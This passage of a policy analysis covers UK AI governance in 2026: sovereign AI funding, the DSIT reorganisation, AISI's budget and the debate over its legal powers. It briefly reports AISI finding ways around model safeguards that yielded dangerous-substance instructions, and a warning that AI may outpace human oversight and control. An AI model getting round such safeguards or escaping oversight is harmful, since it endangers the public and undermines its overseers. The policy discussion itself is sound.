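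The council wanted Britain to keep using foreign AI. According to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026), it defined sovereignty as having enough influence over AI to meet national goals and remain resilient under pressure. It advised Britain to develop selected capabilities and keep "trusted access to leading models". AISI needs that access too, so this part of the advice serves its interests. The proposed trials would also create a need for testing, because a British model used in a hospital or an intelligence agency can do as much damage as an American one.

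George Williamson, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, said that Britain needed its own AI so as not to depend on foreign systems that others could switch off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). A committee of MPs had made much the same demand. According to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*, it wanted to be sure that key technologies could not be cut off "at the whim" of a foreign government.

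The Turing Institute has proposed an open-source British model, which the council asked ministers to consider. Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) had already recommended using public computing power to support open-source development. AISI's researchers could examine every part of such a model, and no foreign government could take it away, but criminals could also download it. Testing before release would be more important for a stronger model.

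The largest request came in September, when executives from defence, finance and infrastructure companies wrote to Narayan and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking for at least £20 billion over five years. They argued that countries without their own computing power and models risk depending on decisions made elsewhere. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the total would include public investment, guaranteed purchases and co-investment, mainly for computing power, electricity and data centres. At £4 billion a year, the request is about 32 times what the fund can spend in an average year and 67 times AISI's annual budget before October.

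The signatories would gain from the spending, so their figure calls for some caution. Cosine signed the letter, as did BT, Leonardo and Telefónica Tech, which had all agreed to help shape Lumen Sovereign, Leonardo through its British arm. The signatories also asked for a fast-track route for buying sovereign AI for urgent national priorities. A faster route could help the government adopt useful systems, but it would leave less time for testing unless it included a safety check from the start.

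IPPR doubts that even ambitious reform would give Britain control of a technology that other countries can't do without. It recommends working with other middle powers to become jointly indispensable to the United States. This seems a more realistic way to protect AISI's access than small shareholdings in British start-ups, because the United States would find it harder to refuse a group of important customers and suppliers than one country. But it would take years of negotiation, and the other countries would have to agree that access for safety testing was worth bargaining for.

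## July to November 2026: new departments, new money and a turn to human control

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister in July 2026, and AISI moved to the centre of government. Ministers then gave AISI more money, but it still had no power to make a company hand over a model. In November, AISI's directors wrote to warn Burnham that AI might develop faster than people's ability to control it.

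### Who is responsible for AI now

DSIT's work went to three departments, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, dated 22 July. BIST took over science, innovation and support for new companies. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took over telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which runs online public services. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, took over AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector.

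Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its job is to lead the government's AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". The fact sheet lists no separate safety task for it, and apart from the name it has little in common with the 2023 taskforce. Narayan, until then a junior minister, became minister of state for AI, with a seat at the cabinet table and posts in the Cabinet Office and BIST.

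The fact sheet doesn't mention the Sovereign AI fund. The business magazine Raconteur reported that BIST and the Cabinet Office would share its governance, which is plausible because the two departments divided responsibility for AI strategy and support for young companies. The Cabinet Office has since announced the fund's investments in OLIX and Fractile, but the British Business Bank, which the government wants to link more closely to BIST, also invested in Fractile. It is unclear which department has the final say over the fund. Narayan is a minister in both departments and also speaks for AISI, so one minister still covers both investment and testing, as in DSIT.

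The Investment Security Unit, which checks takeovers for risks to national security, moved from the Cabinet Office to BIST. If a foreign company tried to buy Fractile, BIST's officials would examine the deal.

Jade Leung links AISI to the new taskforce. Until the end of September she was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up these full-time roles for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Her two government posts let her raise AISI's concerns within a body that ministers set up mainly for growth. They could also put her in an awkward position if AISI criticised something the taskforce wanted, but her old jobs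 combined security and growth even more closely. Narayan thanked her both for building up AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has chosen for data centres.

### The case against breaking up DSIT

Dunlop called the change a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. She writes for the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. She argued that new computer systems, pay adjustments and lost working time can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of its own creation. She also pointed out that neither of Narayan's departments has the Government Digital Service, which includes the government's AI incubator. The Cabinet Office had once run the digital service and had struggled to modernise public services from there.

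Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. Raconteur cited industry estimates of a six-month delay. Liz Kendall had said in January that Britain had two years left to gain a foothold in AI, so the delay would use up a quarter of that time.

Downing Street replied that moving DSIT's work into other departments would put technology at the heart of economic growth. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said the change brought technology closer to industrial policy. These are reasons for moving innovation policy into BIST, but not for putting AISI in the Cabinet Office. A better reason for putting it there is that a loss of control or a large cyber-attack would concern several departments, and the Cabinet Office can coordinate them.

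Hogarth's warning is especially relevant to AISI, whose researchers could earn more at AI companies. There is no public sign so far that the move slowed its work. AISI published its investigation of Mythos 5 in October and its study of AI monitoring in December. At the end of November its website still described it as part of DSIT, which suggests that the move had changed little day to day. AISI's chair was also able to criticise the prime minister's decision publicly and keep his job, which is mildly reassuring about the institute's independence.

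### The October package

On 24 October, a few days before the Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, announced a package of AI spending. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists the following amounts.

| Programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million |
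| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| Four security programmes | £415 million |
| Sovereign AI fund | £60 million |
| Research and procurement | £60 million |
| Local partnerships | £30 million |
| AI Economics Institute (over three years) | £23 million |
| Chip-design academy | £18 million |
| AI challenge prize | £15 million |
| Other programmes | £206 million |
| All listed programmes | £621 million |

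The totals are EconoTimes' own, and the government did not publish them. By this count, about two-thirds of the money went to security. AISI received twice as much new money as the fund, whereas in the 2025 Spending Review the fund received roughly twice as much as AISI. Adding the two rounds together gives AISI £360 million and the fund up to £560 million. The new money increased AISI's total by half and the fund's by 12%.

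The announcement doesn't include a timetable for spending the money, so it is unclear how much AISI's yearly budget will rise. If the £120 million covers the three financial years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, the budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. Over a longer period, the yearly increase would be smaller.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office said the Budget had put "another £500 million" into testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review. Neither figure matches the October list, where the security programmes total £415 million, or £250 million without biosecurity, the largest item, which the November description leaves out. The government may have added new money in the Budget or counted other programmes.

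The label "security" also covers very different kinds of work. AISI, which studies the models themselves, gets 29% of the £415 million. Most of the rest pays for using AI to defend the country. The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre will use AI to look for weaknesses in important computer systems, and the biosecurity initiative will track diseases, develop treatments and use AI to detect biological threats. This work is useful, but it doesn't test whether the next frontier model is safe. The Cyber Shield's £60 million includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity companies, which could just as well count as industrial policy.

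OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million worth of computing, model credits and other help, but no cash. This makes another public laboratory dependent on two companies whose models AISI tests. HM Treasury called the support a "vote of confidence" in Britain's AI talent and its work on biological threats.

The ratios show that ministers wanted to spend a large share of the new AI money on protection, and to be seen doing so. Because the package paid for both growth and safety, the ratios can't show which the government would choose if the two conflicted. The Treasury saw little conflict anyway. It wrote that "the economic opportunities from AI will only be realised if" infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats, and that the spending would give investors the confidence to build in Britain.

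This argument is convincing for cyber defence, because a company that expects constant attacks has good reason to adopt AI slowly, but it is weaker for AISI's most uncomfortable findings. If AISI found a serious danger in a popular model and advised delaying its release, the delay might protect growth in the long run, but businesses waiting for the model would suffer immediately. The Treasury's argument leaves open how much delay is worth accepting.

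### The letter and the four guardrails

On 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

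*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes more of the letter, in which the directors wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will work on more capable systems. They also reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This figure measures how much OpenAI uses AI in research and does not show that AI can already do the research alone.

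The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript. Burnham proposed four principles, which his office called guardrails:

- People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong, and to step in.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
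- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps by working inside the companies.
- AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee, which he will chair, to promote the benefits of AI as well as manage the risks.

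He also had a more immediate reason for concern, because the Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered a cyber-attack that he thought AI tools had made possible. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, asked whether the companies would accept the principles. He noted that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry were asking for intervention. He did not say that any company had agreed to the four principles, and companies that want rules in general may still object to a particular inspection.

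The main change from February 2025 was that the government gave human control more prominence. Peter Kyle had also warned of losing it, but not in his press release, where he promised to "unleash growth". In November 2026 human control was the headline. Burnham's office also freely used the phrase "AI safety", which Kyle had removed from the institute's name. Burnham wanted outside experts to be able to check how companies manage risks, but like Kyle he did not propose requiring companies to get a favourable test result before selling their AI.

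Narayan's emphasis also changed. He opened his reply to a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 with growth and new AI Growth Zones, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, *AI safety* (2025). Ten months later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority".

The word "safety" had returned, but none of Burnham's four guardrails mentions bias. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had already warned in September that AI was doing real damage to people's rights to equality and privacy. The committee of MPs and peers acknowledged that the government had taken important steps on national security, but found that its approach to AI had focused on the benefits for growth.

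Burnham's language was also stronger than AISI's. He said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", whereas the directors stressed that nobody knew how far AI could go in building better AI without people. As a prime minister trying to get 20 governments to act, he had a reason to sound more certain. AISI will need to keep its published findings separate from that campaign, or other countries may see them as British lobbying.

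### Should AISI have legal powers?

Labour's 2024 manifesto, quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government repeated the promise in that year's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, and in January 2025 it said it would make AISI a statutory body. It has done neither. In April 2026, Narayan told Parliament in a written answer that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use", while AISI gathered evidence about the risks.

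Peers debated this on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Tarassenko, who belongs to no party, had drafted a bill to make AISI an independent statutory body with a duty to test advanced AI and advise both the government and Parliament. He argued that without such a law, a future government could repurpose AISI or close it overnight. The bill was unsuccessful in the ballot that decides which members' bills get debating time. Seven weeks after the debate, Burnham moved AISI to another department without an Act of Parliament. The move did AISI no obvious harm, but a less friendly prime minister could do much more damage.

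As Tarassenko described it, his bill would mainly have protected AISI from ministers. Forcing companies to hand over their models or delay a release would require further powers.

Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, said that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors. When Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked why ministers had dropped their original plan, she gave much the same answer. Relying on existing regulators works well for a medical AI tool, which a health regulator can judge better than AISI could, but not for a general model that helps people break into computer systems, because the danger exists before any hospital or bank decides to use the model.

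Some peers opposed more regulation. Lord Young, another Conservative, argued that Anthropic's decision to submit Mythos to AISI showed that companies have a commercial reason to take safety seriously. He also thought new rules would favour large companies that can afford compliance departments. The second point is a good objection to rules for the whole AI industry, but a weak one to rules for a handful of frontier developers.

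AISI's record is the better argument for voluntary access. Besides getting companies to fix weaknesses, it had tested more than 30 models by June 2026, according to Lloyd. Tarassenko said it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. Companies that want AISI's help may explain how a model works and let testers see it early, while companies under a legal order might provide only what the law requires. A badly written law could therefore give AISI access to more models but less useful information about them.

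But access to a model doesn't give AISI control over its release. In *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a Lords exchange on 16 June, a peer said AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway, and wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that AISI had tested both models before launch, which did not answer the complaint.

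In September AISI's access to new models became uncertain. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

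The policy did not last long. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. The US decision restored Britain's early access.

A British law would have helped only partly. It could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, and most would probably comply to keep their British customers. But if the US government told a company not to submit a model, ministers would have to either keep the model out of Britain or allow its sale anyway. The law would be more useful when a company preferred not to cooperate or disagreed with AISI about a risk.

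On 18 November Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed going much further. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of legal power to obtain models, require incident reports or stop a release. The committee wanted a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted regulation and an international convention. The MPs praised AISI but wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". They also acknowledged that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction.

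The committee's argument about growth was close to the Treasury's. It wrote that businesses and the public won't adopt AI they don't trust, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. It thought Britain could also earn money by selling AI testing services abroad. But the committee concluded that trust required new laws, whereas the Treasury's package relied on spending.

By then ministers had become more open to legislation. Narayan (2026) told Byrne in a letter on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. His critics can use the same comparison, because those inspectors had a legal right to enter the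 mills and AISI still has no such right at an AI company.

In early December 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety. On 30 November Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, but he did not announce an AI bill. He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten cyber rules for essential services and data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government's description of the bill includes no power for AISI to demand a model or stop a release. By convention, ministers have two months to answer a select committee, so their reply to Byrne's report is due in mid-January.
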